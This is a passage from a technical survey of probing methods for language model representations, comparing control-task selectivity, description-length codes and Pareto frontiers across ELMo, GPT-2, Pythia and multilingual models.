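Zhu and Rudzicz used a different model, far fewer tags and less training text, and they drew the control labels uniformly. Any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement. A linear probe's rank can't exceed the number of tags, so theirs could use at most 17 directions, compared with 45 on the treebank. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so the advantage of linear probes on ELMo1 may not hold for every model and tagset. Zhu and Rudzicz also tested fastText vectors, where smaller probes did not consistently do better on any of their measures.

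Their rule about early stopping conflicts less with the ELMo1 results than it appears to. On their data, 24,000 steps are about 4 passes through the training text, while in Hewitt and Liang's setup they would be almost 10. A limit in steps is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the amount of text. Low learning rates also slow training, so stopping at a given step may do more harm.

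### Probes for newer models

Later studies usually choose one probe in advance rather than testing how each limit affects selectivity. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) does compare several versions of its probe, using 247 tasks on grammatical features of words. The standard version has one hidden layer of 50 units. Using 100 units, adding a second layer or removing the ReLU barely changed average accuracy.

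Without the ReLU, this probe is linear, with a rank of at most 50. The paper presents the comparison as a test of whether linear probes memorise less, but it measures only accuracy on the real tasks. Hewitt and Liang's tagging probes also had nearly equal accuracies, but their selectivities differed by more than 20 points. The results on the 247 tasks therefore suggest that using a small or linear probe reduces accuracy only slightly, but they do not show how much each probe memorises.

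*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* also uses a hidden layer of 50 units, as a compromise between simple and complex probes. Selectivity for tagging was positive in every layer for five of the six languages, with Igbo as the exception. Since the paper uses only one hidden layer size, we don't know whether a 10-unit probe would have been more selective, or whether the low values for Igbo would have risen.

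*Model Internal Sleuthing* is a broader test, covering 25 models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It compares a linear probe with an MLP that combines three limits: 64 hidden units, weight decay of 0.01 and early stopping. The probes predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base word shared by forms such as "walk" and "walked".

Even with these limits, the MLP was usually less selective than the linear probe on both tasks. The main exception was Turkish, where the MLP was more selective for several model families, especially on lexemes. Similarly, on ELMo1, an MLP with only 10 hidden units was still less selective than a linear probe. But 64 units is not a tight limit for inflection, which has far fewer labels than the lexeme task, and a smaller MLP might have come closer to the linear probe.

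The linear probe in that study also has a form of weight decay, called ridge regularisation. If X contains the training vectors and Y the labels, its weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The study used λ = 0.01 for every model and layer, but the effect of this value depends on how large the numbers in the vectors are. If we multiply all the vectors by 10, XᵀX becomes 100 times as large while λI stays the same, so the penalty is in effect 100 times weaker.

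The same regularization strength λ can restrict a probe heavily on one current model and hardly at all on another, because the models' hidden vectors differ in size. In the middle layers, the largest values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but stay around 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. The extreme values come from a few dimensions, so the vectors as a whole differ by less than this. Rescaling the vectors to a common size or choosing λ separately for each layer would reduce the problem.

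A penalty chosen separately can be tuned on either the real labels or the control labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gives the control probes the penalty that worked best for the real probe on the same part of the data. This follows the rule that both probes need the same settings. But a penalty that suits the real labels may be too strong or too weak for the control, so the control score may not be the highest this kind of probe could reach. Reporting selectivity for several penalties would show whether the result depends on the choice.

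Some researchers prefer to keep a large probe and use the control task only to reject unreliable results. In a study of function vectors, Nadaf used an MLP probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units to find answers that simpler methods had missed. In ten cases, a function vector made a model give the right answer even though the model's output layer could not read that answer from its intermediate vectors. The MLP recovered the answer with enough selectivity in five of them. A 10-unit probe would have memorised less, but if it had failed in those five cases, the answer could have been missing or the probe could have been too small to find it.

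## Comparing layers and models by selectivity

Nearly all of the ELMo results so far come from one layer, ELMo1. Several studies had compared ELMo's layers and found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo1 than from ELMo2. ELMo1 may represent parts of speech better, but words may also be easier for probes to memorise from that layer. To see how much memorisation differs between layers, Hewitt and Liang ran the same probes with default settings on ELMo1, ELMo2 and a baseline called Proj0.

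Proj0 is an untrained contextual layer with random weights that takes its input from ELMo's lowest layer. Each Proj0 vector mixes a word with its neighbours. The lowest layer is trained, though, so Proj0 can still contain what ELMo learned about words in isolation, for instance that words ending in "-ly" resemble each other.

### Three layers of ELMo

The table shows the tagging results. Subtracting selectivity from linguistic task accuracy gives the control accuracy.

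| Probe | Layer | Linguistic task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Linear | ELMo1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| MLP-1 | Proj0 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| MLP-1 | ELMo1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1 | ELMo2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, ELMo1 is 0.6 points ahead of ELMo2 in accuracy but 5.4 points behind in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity could explain both differences. Knowing the word helps with tagging, and a probe may be able to identify words more easily from ELMo1 because it is closer to the word vectors. The control accuracies support this, since the linear probe is 6.0 points more accurate on the random labels with ELMo1. ELMo1 may therefore lead slightly on the real tags because it makes words easier to identify, even if it represents parts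 of speech no better than ELMo2.

By a rough calculation, this effect could account for most of the 0.6-point difference between the layers. If we correct the linear probe's control accuracies for lucky guesses, as before, we find that it has learned the labels of 67 per cent of tokens on ELMo1 and 60 per cent on ELMo2. We assume that the tagging probe can identify the same shares of tokens by word, and that it tags 99 per cent of them correctly. To reach 97.2 per cent overall on ELMo1, it must then tag about 93.6 per cent of the remaining tokens correctly. With the same two rates, its accuracy on ELMo2 would be 96.8 per cent, so word identity would account for 0.4 of the 0.6 points. The tagging probe may rely on word identity more or less than we have assumed.

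The same rates would give Proj0 an accuracy of 97.5 per cent, but its actual accuracy is 96.3 per cent. Proj0 is the easiest of the three layers for a probe to memorise from, so it must lack something else that helps the probe on ELMo1.

Part-of-speech accuracy is nearly the same on ELMo2 and Proj0. ELMo2 is 0.3 points ahead with the linear probe and 0.1 points behind with MLP-1, so accuracy alone doesn't show that ELMo2's training taught it anything about parts of speech. But control accuracy is 10.5 points lower on ELMo2 with the linear probe and 7.3 points lower with MLP-1. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on ELMo2 can't rely on word identity as much, so they must use properties that emerged in training to reach the same accuracy. A 2018 study by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman supports this inference. They trained probes to predict nearby words and found that word identities were easiest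 to recover from untrained contextual layers.

The inference is plausible, but "must" is too strong. A probe can tag "pond" and "lake" correctly without distinguishing between them, as long as their representations mark both as nouns. ELMo's lowest layer may already group such words together, and ELMo2 may preserve the groups while making the words within them harder to distinguish. That would lower control accuracy without much effect on tagging accuracy, even if the contextual layers had learned nothing about parts of speech. To test this, one could compare the probes on words that never occur in their training sentences. Without such a test, the results reopen the question of which layer represents parts of speech better but don't settle it.

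### Dependency edges

Dependency edges give a clearer ranking. The ELMo1 figures differ slightly from those given earlier, presumably because they come from a separate run.

| Probe | Layer | Linguistic task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Proj0 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| Bilinear | ELMo1 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| Bilinear | ELMo2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP-1 | Proj0 | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |
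| MLP-1 | ELMo1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
| MLP-1 | ELMo2 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

Hewitt and Liang write that ELMo2 is more selective than ELMo1 with all probes on both tasks, but the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.2 on ELMo2 and 6.7 on ELMo1, though a difference of half a point could be chance. Control accuracy is highest on Proj0 and lowest on ELMo2 for every probe on both tasks.

Easier memorisation is unlikely to explain why ELMo1 is 5.2 points more accurate than ELMo2 with the bilinear probe. Proj0 is even easier to memorise from, but its accuracy on real edges is 9.8 points below ELMo1's, low enough to make its selectivity negative.

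ELMo1's lead could come from position information, from better syntactic information, or from both. Position information helps a probe predict both the real edges and the control, and the lower control accuracy on ELMo2 may partly mean that positions are harder to read from that layer.

### The reply that the probe is too weak

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe, and they apply that argument to these tagging results. Because MLP-1 shows no advantage for ELMo2 over the baseline, they argue that a more complex probe is needed. The linear probe does show an advantage, but in their view this means only that the information may be more accessible in ELMo2, not that the baseline lacks it.

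They also describe the baseline as ELMo's word-type vectors, or layer zero, but it is Proj0. A probe on Proj0 can use the neighbouring words, because the random layer mixes them in. That ELMo2 has trouble beating it is therefore less surprising than it would be if the baseline vectors ignored context.

They are right that a difference between linear probes doesn't show that information is missing, but a more complex probe is unlikely to rank the layers better. Replacing the linear probe with MLP-1 turned ELMo2's 0.3-point lead into a 0.1-point deficit. Their theorem implies that a perfect probe would do equally well on every layer that preserves the sentence, so it would remove the differences we want to study. If the layers differ in how accessible the information is, we need a way to measure that, such as selectivity or the description lengths discussed in the next section.

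### Two causes of a selectivity gap

A gap in selectivity between two representations has two parts:

selectivity gap = gap in linguistic task accuracy − gap in control accuracy

One representation may be more selective than another because the probe can extract the property from it more easily, or because the probe can identify words from it less easily. Suppose we copy a layer and remove the number that distinguishes "pond", "lake" and "sea" from each other. The probe can still tag all three as nouns, but their random labels are harder to learn. The copy is more selective than the original, although it has no new information about parts of speech and less information about words.

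The GPT-2 experiments by Li and colleagues show how much both parts can change. All three of their methods, including prompting, had lower control accuracy on the untrained copy of the model. The table lists the two parts separately, in percentage points, for their results and for ELMo.

| Comparison | Probe | Change in linguistic task accuracy | Change in control accuracy | Change in selectivity |
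|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo1 to ELMo2 | Linear | −0.6 | −6.0 | +5.4 |
| ELMo1 to ELMo2 | MLP-1 | −0.3 | −4.6 | +4.3 |
| Untrained to trained GPT-2 | Linear | +50.7 | +13.0 | +37.7 |
| Untrained to trained GPT-2 | MLP | +46.1 | +23.9 | +22.2 |
| Untrained to trained GPT-2 | Prompting | +81.1 | +66.8 | +14.3 |

ELMo2 is more selective than ELMo1 entirely because its control accuracy is lower. Trained GPT-2 is more selective than the untrained copy because training raised accuracy on the real tags by more than it raised control accuracy. Prompting gained the most accuracy on the real tags from GPT-2's training, but the least selectivity, because it also became much better at the control task.

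Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this. A prompt works through the model's own layers, so it can steer a trained model's computations towards many tasks, including arbitrary ones. A model with random weights has only noise to steer. A separate probe depends less on the model because it can do some of the computation itself.

Selectivity is also hard to interpret when a probe has learned very little. On untrained GPT-2, it was 5.5 points for prompting, 3.1 for the linear probe and 2.2 for the MLP. A method that always gave the most common label would have a selectivity of 6.0, because the most common real tag covers more tokens than the most common control label. Prompting was therefore the most selective of the three only because it did little more than guess.

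Results for ELMo and GPT-2 also differ on whether training makes memorisation easier. Random labels were easier to learn from Proj0 than from ELMo's trained layers, but harder to learn from untrained GPT-2 than from the trained model. The baselines differ too, because Proj0 keeps ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. They also trained each probe for only one pass through the data, compared with up to 40 passes for Hewitt and Liang. If a probe learns slowly from untrained vectors, one pass may have been too few for it to learn the random labels.

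### Different models and languages

Comparing models from separate studies introduces further differences. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues tested an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023). The probe reached 96 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 63 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 33 points. They judged the probe acceptable because this was in line with Hewitt and Liang's results.

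The selectivity matches that of Hewitt and Liang's tuned linear probe on ELMo1, but the two results are hard to compare because Starace and colleagues used 17 tags instead of 45 and a different collection of English texts. They also stopped training the control probe after the number of steps that the tagging probe had needed. If random labels take longer to learn than real tags, this rule lowers control accuracy and so raises selectivity.

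A comparison is fairer when the text, labels and probe stay the same. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* compares seven models on tagging in six languages. The table shows selectivity for four of the models, using the best layer for each language.

| Model | Swahili | Igbo | Hausa | Luganda | isiXhosa | Naija Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large | 19.1 | 3.3 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
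| AfroXLMR-large | 21.8 | 7.6 | 16.6 | 27.0 | 42.5 | 22.0 |
| AfriBERTa | 18.8 | −0.8 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 14.6 |
| AfroLM | 23.6 | 3.4 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 27.3 |

AfroXLMR-large is XLM-R-large with further training on 17 African languages. It is more selective than the original in all six languages, by an average of 3.8 points. The paper presents this as evidence that the extra training taught the model more about these languages. This conclusion is reasonable because the two models have the same size and architecture. It would be stronger if real-task accuracy rose by a similar amount, because selectivity would also rise if the extra training made individual words harder to identify.

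The largest gain, 7.0 points, is for Luganda, which was not in the extra training data. The paper attributes the good results for Luganda to training on more text from related Bantu languages such as Swahili and isiXhosa.

Comparing selectivity across languages is much less safe. Across the seven models, selectivity ranges from −0.8 to 7.6 for Igbo and from 30.9 to 43.1 for isiXhosa. The paper attributes the low values for Igbo to the models' limited training on its language family, Volta-Niger. But AfriBERTa was trained on Igbo and not on isiXhosa, and its selectivity is still over 30 points higher for isiXhosa. XLM-R-base, which was not trained on Igbo, has higher selectivity for Igbo than AfriBERTa does.

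Differences between the two languages' words are a more likely explanation. IsiXhosa has long words with many prefixes and suffixes, so a test text probably contains many words that never occur in the training text. These new words lower the highest possible control accuracy, but the probe may still recognise their part of speech from a familiar prefix. Igbo words are mostly short and recur more often, which makes memorisation more useful. One could check this by counting the new words in each test set.

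The probes' input may add to the difference. These models split long words into pieces, and the probes received only the first piece's vector. For an isiXhosa word, the first piece may be a prefix that reveals the part of speech without identifying the word. The paper notes that combining the pieces differently could change the results, especially in languages with complex words.

Within each model, selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, and fell slightly at the end. The paper concludes that middle and later layers encode more syntactic information. Selectivity could also rise because word identity becomes harder to read in later layers, as happened in ELMo, so plotting each layer's accuracy on both the linguistic task and the control task would be more informative than plotting selectivity alone.

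Rankings of layers can also change with the probing method. Li and colleagues calculated the average layer at which GPT-2 holds the information for each of five tasks. Part-of-speech information came earliest with their MLP probe but last with prompting. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the MLP average used the weights that the probe learned for mixing the layers, while the prompting average came from counting the attention heads (the components that pass information between words) that the task needed most. But the linear probe's averages, which also came from counting heads, gave an order different from both.

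### Checkpoints of one model

Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself avoids many of these problems. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, from the first training step to step 143,000. For each model, the language, tokens, vector length and control task were the same at every checkpoint.

Control scores hardly changed during training because a linear probe can easily identify words from a layer's vectors, even early on. For tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, the selectivity curve was therefore roughly the real-accuracy curve shifted down by a constant. When selectivity rose during training, it was because the real task had become easier, not because memorisation had changed.

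Subtracting the control made little difference to Wang and colleagues' main result. They tested whether the training loss becomes sensitive to the directions that encode a property before probes improve most at predicting it. Using real scores instead of selectivity changed the order of these two events for only one of the 12 tasks in each model.

The stable control scores seem to conflict with the large drop that Li and colleagues found on untrained GPT-2. Wang and colleagues trained their classification probes for ten passes through the data instead of one, which may have been enough for the probes to learn the random labels from untrained vectors. Neither study varied the number of passes, so this is only a possible explanation.

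Two of the tasks, dependency length and dependency depth, had negative selectivity at every checkpoint in both models. Dependency length is the distance and direction from a word to its head, sorted into nine classes. Dependency depth is the number of steps from a word to the top of the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend heavily on the rest of the sentence, so knowing the word helps the probe more with the random labels than with the real ones.

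Selectivity on these two tasks still rose steadily during training. The control scores barely changed, so the rise means that probes got better at predicting length and depth, even though their scores stayed below the control scores. For comparing checkpoints, the change in selectivity is more informative than its sign.

A lookup table with real labels can show whether a probe is more accurate than word identity alone would allow. In a separate test on the smaller model, Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the start of a sentence whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. A table that used only the last token before the verb was 84.7 per cent accurate. The probe reached about 93 per cent after roughly 1,000 training steps, so it must have used more than that token.

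On the five tasks that involved the frequencies of tokens and token sequences, selectivity was higher than the real score, and sometimes above 1. The test sequences in these tasks are all new, so the control probe's R² is negative. The real probe can still work on a new pair of tokens because its training data includes each token in other pairs.

How far below zero the control score falls depends on how much the control probe's predictions vary. If they are unrelated to the random values but have the same average, then

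R² ≈ −(s / σ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the predictions and σ that of the random values. If the predictions varied half as much as the random values, the control score would be −0.25.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best real score for predicting token frequency was 0.886. With that control score, selectivity would be 1.136, even though a probe that explained all of the variation would score only 1. The extra 0.25 comes from the control probe's poor predictions and is not evidence about the model. If one model's control score is further below zero than another's, the first model will have higher selectivity even when their real scores are equal. For these tasks, the real scores are the better basis for comparing models.

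## Measuring the cost of memorising the control labels

A probe's accuracy shows how well it works after training, but not how much it had to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring both with the description length of the labels, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This includes the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of random labels has to store them in its weights, and the description length counts that storage.

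### Sending labels with a probe

Suppose Alice has the vectors x_1, ..., x_n and their labels y_1, ..., y_n, while Bob has only the vectors. If both also have the same trained probe p, Alice can send the labels in

−Σ log2 p(y_i | x_i)

bits. This sum is the probe's cross-entropy loss, added up over the tokens instead of averaged. Without a probe, Alice can send each of K equally likely labels in log2 K bits. The 950,028 training tokens of the Penn Treebank, with 45 tags, would then take about 5.2 million bits. Voita and Titov report lengths in kilobits, and their compression ratios imply that they count 1,024 bits to the kilobit, which makes this uniform code about 5,095 kilobits long.

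Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though. If Alice didn't have to count the bits needed to send it, a probe that had memorised every label would reduce the total to zero. Voita and Titov use two methods to include the probe in the total.

### The variational code

The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which describes how precisely each weight has to be set. The description length is

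KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i)

where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model cost, and the second is the data cost. Training minimises their sum.

A weight takes more bits to encode if it needs to be more precise. For example, suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is a normal distribution with the same mean. Encoding the weight takes about 5.9 bits if β has a standard deviation of 0.01, but less than half a bit if β has a standard deviation of 0.5. Voita and Titov used a different prior, which favours weights of zero and so removes unneeded units from the probe during training.

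### The online code

The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its starting weights and the training procedure, and divide the data into S portions. Alice sends the first portion with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on it, and Alice uses this probe to send the second portion. They train again on both portions, and so on. If t_1 is the number of tokens in the first portion and p_i is the probe trained on portions 1 to i, the total is

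t_1 log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(labels of portion i + 1 | vectors of portion i + 1)

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1. A probe that learns quickly from few examples therefore has a short code.

The next table shows an invented text with 800 tokens and four possible labels, so the uniform code takes 2 bits per token.

| Portion | Tokens | Bits per real label | Cost of real labels | Bits per control label | Cost of control labels |
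|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.00 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Total | 800 | | 500 | | 920 |

The real labels soon take few bits to encode, because what the probe learns about some nouns also applies to others. Each control label still takes many bits until the probe has seen its word.

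The online code has no separate term for the model, but we can calculate one. Suppose a final probe, trained on all 800 tokens, would need 160 bits for the real labels and 240 for the control labels. Voita and Titov attribute the rest of each online codelength, 340 and 680 bits, to the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference between the online codelength and the final probe's codelength the regret. It should not be negative, because the final probe has trained on all the labels and should fit them at least as well as the earlier probes did.

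Voita and Titov's first portion was 0.1 per cent of the data. Each further portion roughly doubled the amount sent so far, so eleven portions covered everything. Probes can learn real tags from very little text, including when they are trained on current architectures. Wang and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Typical accuracy was 82 per cent with about 177,000 words of training text, and still 72 per cent with a sixty-fourth of that, fewer than 3,000 words.

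### The control task in kilobits

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with MLP-2 at its default size. They used ELMo's two contextual layers and the lowest layer, layer 0, which ignores context. The accuracies come from the treebank's test set, so they differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Layer | Task | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
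|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Linguistic | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| Layer 0 | Control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| ELMo1 | Linguistic | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| ELMo1 | Control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| ELMo2 | Linguistic | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| ELMo2 | Control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

On ELMo1, accuracy on the linguistic and control tasks differs by only 5.6 points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits as the linguistic ones. Voita and Titov write that control codes are at least twice as long as linguistic ones. This holds for both contextual layers, but on layer 0 the control code is only 1.6 to 1.7 times as long.

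The variational probes also show what the extra bits are used for. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, or about 2.1 million weights. The table shows the layer sizes that remained after training and the number of weights calculated from them.

| Layer | Task | Inputs and hidden units left | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Linguistic | 406-33-49 | 17,000 |
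| Layer 0 | Control | 427-214-137 | 127,000 |
| ELMo1 | Linguistic | 664-55-35 | 40,000 |
| ELMo1 | Control | 824-272-260 | 307,000 |
| ELMo2 | Linguistic | 750-75-41 | 61,000 |
| ELMo2 | Control | 815-308-481 | 421,000 |

Hewitt and Liang had to choose smaller hidden layers by hand, while here the training procedure found them. The procedure did not find the smallest probes that would work, since Hewitt and Liang's probes with 10 hidden units were almost as accurate.

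### Why random labels have to be expensive

Part of the gap between the two tasks comes from how Hewitt and Liang draw the control labels. They give each word type in the treebank's training text an independent random label, and there are a little over 40,000 types. If the tag distribution has an entropy of 4 bits, a round figure chosen for illustration, any code needs at least about 160,000 bits on average, or 156 kilobits, to send these labels. This minimum applies to every representation, because the vectors contain no information about the random draw. Real tags have no such minimum, since a few rules can cover thousands of words.

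The control code is therefore almost certain to be longer than the linguistic code once the linguistic code falls well below 156 kilobits, as it does on ELMo1 and ELMo2. This difference shows that the control labels contain more information, which we already knew. The amount by which a control code exceeds the minimum is more informative. This excess grows from layer 0 to ELMo2, which fits the earlier evidence that words become harder to identify in higher layers.

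The linguistic code has an advantage over selectivity because it measures the probe that learned the real tags. On ELMo1, the code is 85 kilobits long, too short to hold an independent 4-bit label for each of 40,000 words, so the probe can't have memorised the whole vocabulary this way.

The probe may still have memorised the labels of the most frequent words, because storing them takes few bits. In the invented text with 10,000 word types used earlier, the 1,000 most common types make up 76 per cent of the tokens, and a table of their labels would take only about 4 kilobits. A neural probe would need more bits, but even three times as many would be a small part of 85 kilobits. Description length therefore penalises a probe much more for memorising rare words than for memorising the frequent words that determine most of its accuracy.

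### Ten settings and five seeds

Voita and Titov tried MLP-1 and MLP-2 with 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 units per hidden layer, and concluded that these choices change accuracy results but not description lengths. The ranges for ELMo1 suggest a different contrast:

| Measure on ELMo1 | Linguistic task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 |
| Variational code (kilobits) | 82–85 | 468–648 |
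| Online code (kilobits) | 87–96 | 477–790 |

By either measure, results were stable for the real tags but varied for the control labels. The longest control codes came from the smallest probes, which could not fit the random labels well, so a researcher measuring the gap between the two tasks still has to consider probe size. The real tags had a shorter code than the control labels in every setting and on every layer.

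Description length has a clearer advantage when comparing layers. Voita and Titov trained the default probe with five random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48 per cent on ELMo1 and 97.31 on ELMo2, but with another it was 97.38 and 97.48, which reversed the ranking. Description length ranked ELMo1 first with every seed, by a clear margin. It is less affected by chance partly because it uses the probabilities of 950,028 labels, while a difference of 0.1 points in accuracy is about 57 of the 56,684 test tokens.

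ELMo1 has a shorter code than ELMo2 on both tasks, so easier word identification might explain some of its lead on real tags. It can't explain the whole ranking of layers, because words are easiest to identify on layer 0, where the code for real tags is longest.

### Was accuracy wrong on layer 0?

On layer 0, the control probe was more accurate than the linguistic probe in eight of the ten settings. Voita and Titov call accuracy "wrong" in these eight cases and say description length is always correct. This assumes a random task should always score worse than a real one.

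I think the accuracies are correct. Layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so its probes can't use context. Like the lookup table described earlier, they can therefore do better on the control labels than on the real tags. The default selectivity of −2.6 points describes these vectors well, since they identify words clearly but contain nothing about context.

The longer code for the control task is also correct, because a probe needs more bits to learn 40,000 arbitrary labels than to learn the usual tags. Once it has learned the arbitrary labels, though, it can apply them to new sentences with fewer errors than it makes on the tags. Accuracy measures only those remaining errors, while description length also includes the bits needed to learn the labels.

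Voita and Titov have a point about the sign of selectivity. In the two settings with 50 hidden units, selectivity on layer 0 was positive, at 0.6 and 1.0 points. A researcher who looked only at the sign would have drawn opposite conclusions about the same vectors from a 50-unit probe and a 100-unit probe.

### Untrained layers

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. They used seven tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, named-entity labelling and coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing). These experiments used different texts and a different probe, so the code lengths are not comparable with those above.

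For tagging, the probe's accuracy on the first contextual layer was 97.8 per cent for the trained network and 95.7 per cent for the untrained one. The online code was 192 kilobits long for the trained network and 294 kilobits, or 53 per cent longer, for the untrained one. Voita and Titov present such results as evidence that description length separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. But the accuracies also differ more than they appear to, because the probe makes almost twice as many errors on the untrained layer.

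They conclude that the two codes agree, which surprised them because an earlier study of image classifiers found that variational codes were much longer than online ones. But for coreference on the second contextual layer, the variational code was longer with training (56.8 kilobits) than without (54.3), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65). Which trained layer was better for named entities and for relations between words also depended on the code. When differences are small, calculating both codes is safer.

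### Accuracy plotted against complexity

Description length adds the bits needed to encode the probe to the bits needed to correct its errors, so the result depends on how we encode the probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that one can always choose a prior that gives a favoured probe a short description. The online code uses no prior over weights, but its length still depends on the training procedure and the type of probe.

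Pimentel and colleagues propose keeping accuracy and complexity separate. They train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex, and the optimal probes together form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises it in one number, but they advise against reporting this number without the plot. The proposal departs from Pimentel's earlier argument, made with other colleagues, for simply using the most accurate probe.

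One of their measures of complexity resembles a control task. They shuffle the labels over tokens, train the probe on them and record its accuracy on the training data, because such labels can be learned only there. A probe that fits more of the shuffled labels counts as more complex. A second version also shuffles the words, so that the probe can't use sentence structure to help it memorise. For linear probes, they also use the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm.

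### One-hot codes and simple probes

Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT and other representations, including a one-hot code that identifies only the word type, on tagging and dependency labelling in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. With the nuclear norm as the measure of complexity, the simplest probes were more accurate on one-hot codes than on BERT. Anyone who cared only about simplicity would have to conclude that one-hot codes encode more grammar than BERT, which Pimentel and colleagues rightly call nonsensical.

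They explain that word identity is the most useful single clue in these tasks, and that a very simple probe can't use much else. A lookup table that gives each known word its most common tag is 86 per cent accurate in English.

The experiment also gave one-hot codes an advantage. Each word started with a random vector, and training adjusted these vectors together with the probe, while BERT's vectors stayed frozen. The nuclear norm measures only the probe's matrix, so it leaves out anything stored in the word vectors. If training made the word vectors ten times as large and the matrix ten times as small, the predictions would stay the same but the measured complexity would fall by 90 per cent. Rank has a related weakness, since a low-rank matrix can still use thousands of learned word vectors. A description length that included these vectors would account for the information they store.

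This result is a warning against choosing probes for simplicity alone, but it doesn't apply to selectivity in the same way. Selectivity would count against one-hot codes, because a probe on them can easily learn the control labels of all known words. Its control accuracy would be very high and its selectivity probably negative.

Selectivity also has the problem of reducing two quantities to one. It treats a one-point gain in linguistic accuracy as cancelled by a one-point rise in control accuracy. Plotting the two accuracies against each other avoids this assumption. When Hewitt and Liang's tagging probes on ELMo1 are plotted this way, the rank-10 linear probe is at one end of the frontier, with 97.0 per cent linguistic and 64.0 per cent control accuracy. MLP-1 with dropout is at the other, with 97.5 and 93.4 per cent. A researcher can then see that the last half point of linguistic accuracy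 comes with 29 more points of control accuracy, and decide whether it is worth having.

The ranking of representations can also depend on how complexity is measured. For Finnish tagging, fastText had a larger hypervolume than BERT using nuclear norm (0.90 against 0.86), but a smaller one using rank (0.78 against 0.80).

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging is too easy to reveal much about contextual representations, and recommend full dependency parsing, where the probe predicts the head of every word in a sentence. With shuffled-label accuracy as the measure of complexity, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.79 for tagging and fastText's was 0.75. The gap was much wider for parsing, with 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

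### Recent uses of description length

Some recent studies report description length instead of accuracy and selectivity. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to test for features of speech sounds, because a probe may do well even on random labels. To compare languages whose datasets differ in size, it divides the length of the uniform code by the description length.

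van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used the variational code to follow seven tasks through the training of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Their baseline was the untrained model, so they measured how much shorter the code became with training. It began to shorten after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off around step 10,000. This baseline shows what training contributed, but a code can shorten because the property or the words themselves became easier to read from the vectors. Control labels, sent with the same code at each checkpoint, would help to distinguish the two.

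Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, combined the online code with random labels. They trained probes on Chronos-Bolt, a time-series forecasting model, to tell whether a wave's frequency was above or below a threshold. They report the space saving, 1 − L / L_uniform, where L is the description length. The saving was close to 1 for the real labels in the model's four decoder blocks, and zero or negative for the random ones.

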